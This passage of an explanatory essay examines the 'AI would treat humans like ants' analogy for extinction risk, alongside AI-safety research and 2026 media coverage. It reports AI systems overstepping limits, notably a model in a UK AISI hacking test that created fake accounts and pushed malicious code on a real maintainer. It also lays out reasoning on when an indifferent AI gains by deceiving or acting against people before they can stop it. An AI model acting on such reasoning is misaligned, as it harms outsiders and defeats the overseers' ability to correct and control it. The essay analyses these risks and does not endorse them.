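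Some commenters thought she had understated the barrier. One pointed out that people already communicate with ants a little, mostly to trick them into eating poison. Others argued that ants can't plan a job or adapt to instructions, and that a superintelligence might find people just as hard to employ. In a later discussion, a commenter imagined a toddler offering to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. The toddler speaks the language and is willing to work, but most parents would pay to keep them out of the kitchen.

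### Force and replacement

People who expect an AI to trade with them often appeal to comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. In his example, England needs 100 hours to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine. If each country makes one unit of each, England works 220 hours and Portugal 170. If England makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two of wine and they swap a unit of each, England works 200 hours and Portugal 160. Both countries gain, even though Portugal can make both goods faster than England.

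An essay on the forum LessWrong, *why comparative advantage does not help horses*, points out that this result assumes that either country can refuse to trade and be left alone. If the dictator of England conquered Portugal instead, it would still be efficient for him to have the Portuguese make wine, but whether they benefited would depend on what he wanted. A superintelligence with enough power could likewise assign people jobs by comparative advantage and not pay them.

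Being able to talk doesn't prevent this. In the discussion under Grace's essay, Lorenzo Buonanno relayed the point that slave owners did not trade with slaves. Another commenter, Robin, replied that an exploitative exchange is still a trade, and gave the example of monkeys in Bali that steal tourists' belongings and return them for snacks. But the monkeys are holding the goods, and a tourist can't easily take them back by force, so the monkeys meet Ricardo's condition better than slaves did.

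A superintelligence might also find something better than people. One commenter suggested that people should try to be like gut bacteria, which their hosts feed in return for help with digestion. Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, answered that human bodies are the best equipment for only an extremely narrow range of goals. He thought that an AI that kept people only because they were useful would inevitably phase them out. He also doubted that an AI would ever be strong enough to take control but too weak to benefit from replacing people.

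In the previous section, *c* was what an AI's project loses if it spares people. For one person, *c* is *r* − *v*, where *r* is what the AI could get from the land, energy and materials that keep the person alive, and *v* is the value of that person's work to the AI. While *v* is greater than *r*, *c* is negative, and even an indifferent AI does better by keeping the person alive. Once the AI has a machine that does the same work with fewer resources, *v* falls, and *c* may become positive.

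This happened to horses when cars arrived. A horse could still pull a cart, so its *v* was above zero, but for many owners it had fallen below the price of hay. By one commenter's figures, the number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959. Comparative advantage implies that the weaker party will always have something useful to do, but not that the work will pay enough to live on.

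Grace had conceded part of this. Ants can do things that people can't, whereas an AI may eventually do everything that people can, and people would then be less useful to it than talking ants would be to us. She still expected people to have niche uses for a while, since an AI could become very powerful before it became better than them at everything. Her essay is a good reason to stop using "we don't trade with ants" as proof that an AI wouldn't trade. But being useful would protect people only temporarily, and least of all if the AI could take what it wants.

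Offering to move out of the way also helps only if people are obstacles rather than material for the AI to use, and if they have somewhere else to go.

### People would have made the AI

In a debate about the analogy, one critic thought the most important difference between the two cases was that people will decide how to build and train an AI, while ants did not design the human brain. The critic asked readers to imagine that ants had designed it, and had made people find ants as lovable as puppies and harming one as painful as touching a hot stove. People might then still kill some ants when they absolutely had to, but would mostly leave ants alone.

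Another participant doubted that it would matter when the gap in power was so large. If a colony of ants arranged itself into an English sentence asking people not to hurt them, this commenter expected people to be excited for a few days or weeks and then carry on as before.

The two were discussing different things. An appeal to mercy or gratitude works only on someone who already has some. An indifferent AI could know who built it and not treat this as a reason to do anything. The ants in the first example put concern for ants directly into the brain instead of relying on gratitude, which means that they chose *w*, the weight that people give to ants' welfare.

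The imaginary ants got exactly the feelings they wanted, but AI companies can't yet choose *w* so precisely. *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?*, an essay that the animal rights group Rise for Animals published in October 2026, reports that Soares thinks the central problem is that nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about people at all.

People have an opportunity that ants never had. The anthill comparison leaves it out, although Hawking's closing plea depends on it. The objection gives a reason to think an indifferent superintelligence is less likely, but it doesn't make one any safer if somebody builds it by mistake.

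People also influence AI systems through the human writing those systems learn from. Christiano counted this as a reason to expect a little kindness. In the Rise for Animals essay, Lindsey Soffes saw it as a reason for alarm. She quoted Sam Tucker of the group Open Paws, who said that people often justify their treatment of animals by citing their own greater intelligence, and asked what would happen if an AI learned to think that way about people.

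Human writing contains plenty of both attitudes, and neither Christiano nor Tucker can show which one an AI would act on. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, which needs no excuse to harm people, Tucker's AI has absorbed a human excuse for mistreating the less intelligent.

### Anthills and ants

Builders destroy anthills, but they have not come close to wiping out ants. Schultheiss and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, estimated that almost 20 quadrillion ants (2 followed by 16 zeros) are alive at any time. They collected 489 studies in which researchers had counted ants by standard methods. They used the number of ants per square metre of leaf litter to calculate a total for each type of habitat, such as tropical forest or savanna. This gave about 3 quadrillion ants foraging on the ground, and they then added ants in trees and ants that stay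 in the nest.

The world's ants contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, more than all wild birds and mammals combined and about a fifth as much as all humans. In *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, Fayle and Klimes (2022) calculated that there are 2.5 million ants for every person. They warned that the estimated total could be too high if researchers had mostly counted ants in undisturbed places. But they thought the estimate was more likely to rise, because it left out ants that live underground and because another survey had found roughly 1,000 ants per square metre in tropical forests, compared with Schultheiss and colleagues' figure of at most 58.

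A colony of a million ants, the size Grace imagined in the cafeteria, is one 20-billionth of the world's ants. The same share of humanity is less than half a person. If Hawking's dam shows how a superintelligence would treat people, a listener could reasonably expect it to do very little harm to the human species.

Hawking and Musk obviously meant something worse than the loss of one colony among many. Their comparison works only if humanity is treated as a single colony, with no others elsewhere. This is fair if the AI's project covers the whole Earth, since practically everyone lives here. But the anthill gives no reason to expect a project of that size. That expectation depends on the argument that an AI can nearly always use more matter and energy, and the ants only illustrate this argument.

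"Ants" is also a much broader category than "people". Biologists have named more than 15,700 species and subspecies of ant, while humanity is a single species. A better comparison would be with particular ant species, some of which have fared badly.

Liu, Sarnat and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna*, studied the ants of Fiji. There were no counts going back centuries, so the team sequenced DNA from museum specimens, because growing and shrinking populations leave different traces in the genome. They found that 79 per cent of the species that live only in Fiji are in decline. The declines began after people arrived about 3,000 years ago and have sped up in the past 300 years. Ant species that reached the islands recently are increasing.

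The species in decline were mainly those that cope badly with disturbance to their habitat. University of Maryland's *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline* (2025) adds that the researchers could not pinpoint the cause, though the newly arrived ants are probably part of it. These species are declining, not extinct. Still, Fiji may illustrate harm without hatred better than the dam does, because the harm affects whole species, nobody needed to dislike the ants, and scientists had to read the ants' genomes to discover it.

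Like the hardier ants, people can live in a wide range of conditions. They live in deserts and in the Arctic, and they can make clothes and heat their houses. But everyone needs breathable air and food that grows in sunlight, and the changes Soares and Christiano had in mind, a darkened Sun or a ruined climate, would be far more drastic than turning a forest into farmland.

Someone who expects extinction can also reply that ants have survived because people are still fairly weak and don't want very much. People can't turn most soil into anything they value more, and they have no use for ants as material. They also need ants, which turn over up to 13 tonnes of soil per hectare a year and spread seeds. Schultheiss and colleagues found the least ant activity in urban green spaces, about a sixth of the level in savannas. That difference fits the idea that ants do worse where people control more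 of the ground, though climate may explain some of it.

If people ever surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and gave no thought to life on Earth, the ants would freeze along with everything else. This is a good reply to the point that ants have survived alongside people, and it makes their survival weak evidence that people would survive a superintelligence. But it also makes ants equally weak evidence for human extinction, because nobody has seen what happens to ants when the builders have no limits.

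### Do ants count?

Hawking's "too bad for the ants" persuades listeners who agree that an anthill matters less than a dam, but some people don't agree. In the Rise for Animals essay, Soffes discussed a news anchor who told Soares that she doesn't think twice about killing an ant in her kitchen and putting down poison to keep others away. She kills the ant because she doesn't want it there, not because she hates it, and she expected an AI to reason about people in the same way.

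Soffes saw this as an admission. She argued that when AI experts describe their worst fears, they describe the treatment that people defend as acceptable for other animals. She thought human extinction might not be the worst outcome, because an AI could farm people, breeding and slaughtering them as people do with livestock. Her remedy was for people to start caring about animals for their own sake, since people are unlikely to teach an AI something they can't teach themselves.

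Her farming scenario depends on people being useful to the AI. Given Bensinger's point about better equipment, they are unlikely to stay useful, since an AI that could design a machine for the job would have no reason to keep a human farm. Her remedy is also uncertain. Kinder human behaviour might improve the text that AI systems learn from, but engineers wouldn't learn from it how to give a system a particular goal.

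Her argument about what the ant images assume is stronger. Someone who uses them may be claiming that most people give ants almost no weight, which an animal advocate can accept as a fact about people while deploring it. Or they may be claiming that people are right to give ants almost no weight because ants are so much less intelligent. Anyone who accepts the second claim will have trouble explaining why a superintelligence would be wrong to do the same to people.

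The warning depends only on the first claim, because it is a prediction about what an AI would do, whether or not the AI would be justified. Soffes and the anchor differ greatly in how much weight they give to ants, and nobody would explain this by saying that one of them is cleverer. Their difference is slight support for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence can go with almost any goal.

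Research on whether insects can feel anything could change how people respond to the comparison. If ants can suffer, the engineer who floods the valley does something worse than most listeners suppose, and "too bad" is a less comfortable answer. People who care about suffering might then move more anthills. If ants feel nothing, the comparison understates the danger, because people have far more to lose. Neither finding would change the behavior of an agent whose *w* is zero.

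### What the argument needs

The argument behind the ant images depends on three conditions. One side must be powerful enough that the other can't refuse or resist. Sparing the weaker side must leave the stronger side with less of something it wants, even after counting how useful the weaker side is to it alive. And the stronger side must give the weaker side's welfare no weight, or too little to outweigh that loss.

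The victims don't have to be small, silent or simple-minded like ants. Europeans could talk to Native Americans, who were just as intelligent, and traded with them. They still took much of the land once they had the power to and wanted it more than the trade. Some settlers hated the people they drove out, but others took land only because they wanted somewhere to farm.

The argument doesn't depend on the story's other details, such as the dam producing green energy, the ants having had no part in designing the engineer, or plenty more ants living in the next valley. The last two can still mislead people about how likely the danger is and how far it would extend. Ants are useful in the comparison mainly because hardly anyone hates them, so a listener who pictures the flooded nest doesn't look for a villain.

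## Is hostility really absent from the danger?

People can switch off a computer, at least for now, so an AI that needs to keep running to reach its goal has a reason to stop them. The ant images leave this reason out, since ants can't switch off a dam. The images were meant to correct the Terminator picture, but they may overcorrect by suggesting that a dangerous AI would hardly notice people.

Suppose a finished project is worth *G* to an AI, and people will stop the project with probability *q* unless the AI acts against them first. The AI expects to lose *k* by acting against them, whether by force or deceit, and *k* includes the risk that it fails. An AI that gives people no weight does better by acting whenever *q* × *G* is greater than *k*. If people have a 5 per cent chance of stopping a project worth 100, the AI does better by acting whenever *k* is less than 5. For the dam engineer,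 *q* is zero because ants can't stop the dam.

This is instrumental hostility, the attitude of the householder who puts down ant poison. The possibility that people might build a rival superintelligence, which worries Soares, raises *q* in the same way.

A superintelligence with its own power stations and chip factories might have as little to fear from people as the engineer has from ants. But it would start out in a building that people own. At that stage *q* is well above zero, but *k* is also high, because an open attack would probably fail. Deceit is usually easier than force, so an AI might behave well and hide its plans. The ant images describe the period after people have lost the power to interfere, but an AI would have most reason to be hostile before then.

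### The case for the Terminator comparison

In March 2021 the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on the podcast *The Weeds* and asked fellow journalist Kelsey Piper whether the danger was real. Piper said that AI risk didn't look much like the film, and made fun of stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity". The blogger skluug (2022), in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, thought the honest answer to Yglesias's question was yes, apart from the time travel.

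The essay argues that the film and the serious warnings both depend on the claims that people may build an AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Skynet doesn't hate anyone, and the assassin it sends has no emotions. According to skluug, people who complain about Skynet's hatred may be thinking of *The Matrix*. In skluug's account, HAL 9000 also kills for a purpose, turning on the crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission.

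The essay also suggests that experts deny the resemblance because they know many people find *The Terminator* silly and don't want them to find AI risk silly too. But people find the film silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity in it, which is exactly what the experts are warning about. People who hear "it's not like *The Terminator*" and then a description of something very similar may wonder what the speaker is hiding.

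Yglesias agreed in *The case for Terminator analogies*, an essay in his newsletter Slow Boring. He distinguished the android in the leather jacket, who gets most of the screen time, from Skynet's nuclear war, which happens offscreen, and considered only the war relevant to AI risk. He also valued the films for their politics. In the second film the heroes destroy the research that would lead to Skynet, and in the third they learn that they only delayed Skynet. Yglesias thought this outcome was realistic, because the American military is competing with Russia and China and would not stop its research after one act of sabotage.

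The anthill leaves out this competition. Hawking's dam has one engineer in charge, and nobody is hurrying to flood the valley first.

The films are still a poor guide to motive, though not for Piper's reason. Skynet wants to survive, but neither film gives it a goal that survival would serve. Yglesias filled this gap by supposing that someone had told Skynet to eliminate threats and that it had applied the order to everyone, but the speech he quotes from the first film mentions no such order. In the second film, the war starts because the operators panic, so a viewer could reasonably conclude that they should have left Skynet alone. Leaving a paperclip maximiser alone would save nobody, because it would still want the atoms in people's bodies to make paperclips.

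The films also make the fight too even. In the essay, skluug concedes this and notes that there would be no film if humans had no chance. Skynet never invents anything like the molecular machines in Yudkowsky's chapter. skluug therefore calls the real danger "worse than Terminator". It also means that, as with the anthill, people would have to prevent the fight rather than win it.

In an article for Vox, the journalist Dylan Matthews argued that an AI disaster would be "creepier" than Terminator, and used two scenarios from Paul Christiano as examples. In the second, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant every kind of influence, with control of the military as a central example, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

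### Five ways to kill everyone

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways in which AI could lead to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. They first ask whether there was an intent to kill and, if so, whether it belonged to states, other institutions, individuals or the AI itself. A case that fits more than one category goes into the first one it fits. They wrote a story for each category to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and they don't present any of the stories as inevitable.

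| Who intends to kill? | What happens in the story | Closest attitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | A robot economy covers farmland with solar panels, and people starve | Indifference |
| States | Armed drones enforce automatic "red lines", and small clashes grow into a world war | Instrumental hostility |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a deadly pathogen | Instrumental hostility |
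| Individuals | Small groups who want humanity dead rehearse the attack in simulated worlds | Malice, in some cases |
| The AI | AI systems seize power, then harvest living things for materials and fuel | Instrumental hostility |

The attitudes in the last column are not part of the taxonomy, but they show that the anthill analogy covers little of it. Hawking's dam belongs in the first row. The clearest malice is in the fourth row, and it is human. Some members of these groups want revenge for past genocides or for damage to the environment, and some want to feel powerful. Others believe they would be ending human suffering, which is not malice. An AI could help any of these people without hating anyone.

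The story in the first row begins harmlessly. Language models take over business correspondence because they are more intelligent and more patient than human staff. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and many people come to think of theirs as friends. Some countries grant robots legal rights, and AI advisers to politicians perform so well that AI systems eventually hold office themselves. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon outdo people at nearly all the remaining work. People become a minority of consumers and voters, with little money or political power. Farming earns less than solar panels do, so food runs short, and in some regions the machines' pollution is poisonous to humans. Within a few years, most of the remaining people have died of hunger or other side effects.

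In Hawking's example, an engineer decides to flood the valley, but in this scenario people die because of many separate decisions. Most of these decisions looked sensible at the time, and the victims made some of them.

But even this story contains some deliberate killing. Some of the starving people try to regain control by force, and the machines kill them "as pests". Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional if someone sets out to kill only some people and nearly everyone dies as a result. The story still counts as unintended because most people in it die of hunger, not in the fighting. But as soon as people resist, the machines stop treating them as a builder treats ants and start treating them as a householder does.

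The AI in the last row eventually uses people as building material, as in Yudkowsky's sentence. People often quote Hawking's anthill and Yudkowsky's atoms to make the same point, that AI could destroy us without hating us, but the two belong to different categories in this taxonomy because flooding a nest is a side effect, while taking someone apart for their atoms is hard to do unintentionally.

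### Models that voiced ill will

In 2025, researchers trained some AI models that came close to making the speeches Yudkowsky had expected only from "Evil Hollywood AIs".

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, a normally polite and helpful OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of a user asking for code. In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and did not mention the flaw. The examples contained nothing about people, AI or power. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, and it gave some users dangerous advice.

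The model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment because training on one narrow task had changed the model's behaviour in general.

The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with requests that asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become misaligned, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect. The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever supplies it. An assistant that secretly gives people dangerous code is behaving like a villain, and the model may have learned to play the villain in other conversations too.

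These answers sound more like malice than like either of the other two attitudes. They also weaken Yudkowsky's early argument that human instincts do not appear in software by themselves. He was probably right, but a language model learns from an enormous amount of writing by people who have those instincts, including stories about murderous robots, so it can learn to express hatred without an evolutionary history in which hatred was useful.

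Expressing hatred is different from acting on it, and an actor can deliver a murderer's lines without wishing anyone dead. Most of the evidence in this study is the models' written answers to questions. These answers don't show whether the models would give up other goals to hurt someone, which is what a negative *w* would mean. But a model that played a villain while controlling real equipment could do the same damage as a malicious one.

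### The software maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, could break into computers. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network the institute had built. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the test ran without the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general-release models.

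A mistake in the instructions also put the intended route off limits, which made the task very difficult and perhaps impossible to complete within the rules (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). After its permitted attempts failed, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It searched the site and found a project that it believed the machine downloaded software from. The people who ran the project had no connection with the test.

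Mythos 5 then tried to reach its target by corrupting that software, which is called a supply-chain attack. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. At one point it told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". The attack failed, and the institute found no real-world harm. In all, Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Anthropic called the fake accounts "a severe form of dishonesty".

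Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so it may have thought they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident. During a long task, a summary periodically replaces the full record of the work so far, and the model continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed the wording that described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary in a simulation without internet access.

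The added information did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, though the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they asked the model directly about the maintainer, it took about four additions before it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test.

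The researchers then added a section to the summary that told Mythos 5 not to attack the maintainer. It still attacked in three of 25 replays, which they found concerning, but the attack rate had fallen from 100 per cent to 12 per cent. The model mostly obeyed this direct order, whereas the information that a real person would suffer made no measurable difference to what it did.

### Which attitude was it?

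Nothing in these findings suggests malice. A malicious agent would have welcomed a human victim from the start, but Mythos 5 turned to the maintainer's project only after its permitted attempts had failed. Its conduct looks like instrumental hostility, because it chose and deceived a target to complete a task. The maintainer was a possible means of access, rather than an obstacle like the ants at the dam.

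Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and others like it to two alignment problems. One is a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, which is close to a definition of instrumental hostility. The other is motivated reasoning, or reaching a conclusion because it is convenient.

In the replays, for example, Mythos 5 often noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was simulated. Human programmers use such assistants all the time, so the file wasn't evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that the models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real, which would have made the attack acceptable.

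This makes it harder to infer an attitude from the attack. If an agent isn't sure that its victim exists, the earlier condition for sparing someone at a cost of *c* also includes *p*, the probability that the victim is real:

*w* × *p* × *L* > *c*

An agent attacks if it cares about people but is convinced that the maintainer is fictional (*p* is zero), or if it knows the maintainer is real but doesn't care (*w* is zero). The researchers tried to separate these explanations by raising *p*. The attacks continued, which points to a low *w*. But if the model adjusts *p* to suit the task, new information may not raise it for long. Mythos 5 could say the maintainer was real when asked, then decide the opposite when it resumed the task.

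Some of the attacks look more like Musk's road crew, who never think about the ants. In the replays, the share of attacks that included any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems ranged from 11 to 57 per cent, depending on the model. The researchers warned that they relied heavily on the models' own written reasoning and answers, and that it is unclear how anyone could verify these.

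Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. In a second experiment, the institute tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never did. Opus 5.5's reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or outside the task. When Mythos 5 held back, it was mostly because of practical obstacles, such as failing to get an email account.

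Opus 5.5 may therefore be better behaved, but Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was due to that suspicion. A model would get the same score whether it refrained because it cared about the outsider, because of its instructions or because it thought researchers were watching. GPT-6 Astra's attacks are hard to interpret too, because in 89 per cent of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tools were returning fabricated results.

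The incident is a long way from superintelligence. It was also closer to *The Terminator* than to the anthill in that the maintainer could resist, and the malicious code never got into the project.

### The genie and the sociopath

In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such incidents "genie-like behavior", because a genie may grant a wish in a way that nobody expected. The article describes an AI agent in Australia whose user wanted a place in an early morning gym class. The agent hacked into the gym's booking system and cancelled another person's reservation. That person was in the way, like the ants, but the agent had to cancel their place on purpose.

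The genie comparison shows how an ordinary request can lead to harm, which the anthill comparison doesn't. It is less useful for explaining deception, because a genie in a story usually has no need to deceive anyone.

In his 2026 essay "Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a danger that does include deception. He expects that, unless someone invents new techniques, a superintelligence will lie, cheat and steal whenever this benefits it, and will not care who lives or dies. An imaginary optimist in the essay objects that neither humans nor today's language models are like this. Byrnes replies that humans have reason to be kind because of their social instincts, and language models because they learn by imitating humans. He thinks an AI that learned mainly by pursuing goals would have neither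 reason to be kind.

A ruthless sociopath gives other people's welfare the same weight the builder gives the ants', so *w* is zero for both. But unlike the builder, who knows nothing about what ants want or fear, the sociopath understands people well enough to charm or frighten them. This callousness combines indifference with a good understanding of the victim. It allows for the flooded valley when people are merely nearby, and the fake accounts when they can help or interfere.

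"Sociopath" describes a kind of person, and many people who hear it will think of a film killer who enjoys killing. That would bring back the malice that Hawking and Yudkowsky were trying to remove. Calling an AI a sociopath also assumes that *w* is zero, so it doesn't answer Christiano's reasons for expecting an AI to be slightly kind.

One reader of the essay found the comparison reassuring, reasoning that if human sociopaths can live fairly peacefully under laws and social norms, perhaps sociopathic AIs could too. But laws restrain a ruthless person because other people together are strong enough to catch and punish them. An AI that could easily get around the law would not have that reason to obey it.

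## Did journalists and the public take the point?

People who hear the anthill comparison might repeat it, understand that it denies malice, or become more worried about AI, and they can do any one of these without the others. A newspaper can repeat the comparison without mentioning that the builder bears the ants no ill will. A reader can understand that the machine wouldn't hate anyone and feel relieved, while someone else can become very frightened of AI after hearing only a percentage. There is a fair amount of evidence about repetition and worry, but very little about understanding.

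### Hawking in the newspapers

In October 2015, The Independent ran a headline about Stephen Hawking that said AI could wipe out humanity because "humans will be like ants". Someone who read only the headline would learn that people will be weak and could die, but could easily imagine a machine that enjoys stamping on them.

The article underneath is much better. In the second sentence, the reporter writes that Hawking warned computers could become so competent that they kill us "by accident". The reporter then explains that the question was about "Terminator-style 'Evil AI'" and quotes the anthill passage in full. If anything, "by accident" goes too far the other way, because Hawking's engineer may know about the nest and flood the valley anyway, which most people wouldn't call an accident.

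CNNMoney used a neutral headline about Hawking answering questions on Reddit. The article opened with his favourite song, by Rod Stewart, and his opinion that women are a mystery. Further down, the reporter wrote that Hawking had rejected the idea of a "Skynet-like evil" and quoted his anthill analogy in full. CNNMoney used a picture of Hawking, while The Independent added a gallery on the history of AI.

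Both newsrooms therefore repeated Hawking's ant comparison together with his denial of malice. He had put the two in neighbouring sentences, so anyone who quoted the comparison was likely to quote the denial as well. The Independent's headline shows that they could be separated when an editor had room for only one.

Some people who had worried about AI for years were delighted. On an online forum they used, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute called the coverage a huge success and wrote that "Properly discussed AI risk is now officially mainstream". The donor was especially pleased that the gadget site Engadget had mentioned Steve Omohundro, whose argument about AI and resources Hawking had cited.

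Another member of the forum thought Hawking had got the point across, but wanted a short explanation of how a goal can go wrong, which the anthill story leaves out. The member wrote one in which someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie blows the building up.

The donor was right that mainstream outlets had repeated a careful version of the argument, but nobody seems to have asked their readers whether they understood it.

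### After Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), his post drew more than 110 million views. The story grew when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent.

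Within a week, even Tom's Guide, a site known mainly for product reviews, had explained the warning in *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread when so many earlier ones had not. The science writer Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, suggested that the warning may have been the final straw for people already uneasy about AI. He complained that journalists had shown remarkably little interest in where the claims came from.

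The most widely quoted lines from Coxon and Hubinger included no motive for an AI to kill people. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also expected superhuman systems to be able to hack anything and to acquire real power and resources. Journalists who wanted to give a motive had to find it elsewhere, and many left it out.

The Axios article on the 110 million views, for example, lists things an advanced system could do, such as deceiving its overseers, copying itself and resisting shutdown. It compares the danger to a flight where Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This is a good way to ask how much risk people will accept, and it doesn't imply that the danger comes from hatred. But it gives no reason to think that an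 AI would be dangerous, so readers who want a reason may fall back on the films.

On the same day, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) did touch on motive. It reported that experts don't think Claude, Grok and ChatGPT are "plotting" to end the world, but also that some AI agents had recently acted "autonomously and maliciously". In computer security, "malicious" often just means harmful, as in malicious code. Readers who don't know this usage will probably think the agents acted out of spite.

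### Films, motives and pictures

Several writers begin with science fiction. Steven Greenhut's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (R Street Institute, 2026) opens with people who are "steeped in dystopian movies" and tempted to build a bunker. CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026) opens with humans losing control to computers, "one of the oldest plots in science fiction". Its correspondent, David Pogue, had heard the anthill story from Tegmark in 2015.

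Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik (2026) wrote in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* that people used to associate the scenario mainly with the Terminator films. Jewish World Review carried the column on 8 October, but he probably wrote it for his own paper about a week earlier, since it links to two Los Angeles Times stories and uses "Tuesday" to date news that the paper covered on Wednesday, 30 September.

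Other writers asked what a machine would want. Moran (2026) put the question in his headline, *Hey, Siri! Why Would AI Want to Kill Humanity?*, and the article's keywords include "instrumental convergence", the theory behind the ant images. Klare (2026), in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, described superintelligent AI as a mathematical construct with "its own aspirations and preferences". He expected it to owe its creators no loyalty and to pursue its own interests, which may or may not match humanity's. This is a fair description of misalignment, though "aspirations" makes the machine sound rather like a person.

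Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argued that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and would not "seek to exterminate us deliberately". He replaced the hateful machine with a caring one. Yudkowsky denied that the AI would hate us or love us, and Franzen's argument shows why the second denial matters. Franzen also assumed that intelligence brings good values with it, which contradicts the orthogonality thesis. VentureBeat illustrated his article with an AI-generated picture of a robot staring at knives.

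The sociologist Ellis Cashmore came closest to the original argument in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* (2026), which is illustrated with a picture of a robot. The summary at the top explains that people imagine AI rising against them because they attribute human emotions and drives to it. It adds that an unfeeling AI competing for resources could still develop a tendency to preserve itself.

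The table lists eight pieces in order of publication and compares their headlines, opening passages and main pictures. One of them, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), appeared on local television stations' websites.

| Piece | Films or science fiction? | Motive for the AI | Picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Axios, 9 September | No | Recent agents acted "maliciously" | An illustration by a staff artist |
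| Brown, 17 September | No | None, though it could "exterminate humanity" | An AI and a human reaching out to each other |
| R Street Institute, 18 September | Terminators in the headline | None | A stock image |
| Franzen, 21 September | Only as a childhood enthusiasm | It would value humanity | A robot staring at knives |
| Klare, 30 September | No | "Its own interests" | Protesters in London |
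| Ball, 7 October | Old stories about intelligent machines | None | Coxon on television |
| Hiltzik, 8 October | The Terminator films | None, since he blames the people in charge | An agency picture |
| Cashmore, 23 October | No | No human emotions, but perhaps self-preservation | A robot |

None of the eight headlines or openings mentions ants, and only Cashmore's directly corrects the idea that a dangerous AI would have human feelings. Eight pieces, several of them opinion columns, are too few to show how common each approach was. But they suggest that journalists can cover extinction at length without explaining that an AI wouldn't need to hate people to destroy them. That point was part of the news in 2015 because Hawking had made it himself, whereas the 2026 news was about a resignation and a percentage.

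Cook still compared people to ants and spiders that September, but did not mention a building project. The science writer Cribb (2026), in *How AI thinks it might end humans*, asked ChatGPT how AI could make people extinct. Its answer included the clearest denial of malice, that AI "wouldn't necessarily need to hate humans or become conscious to be dangerous".

ChatGPT learned from human writing, so its answer suggests that the denial is common in writing about AI. The answer can't show how many readers have understood the denial. Cribb illustrated the article with an AI-generated picture of AI making humans extinct.

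### Blaming people instead

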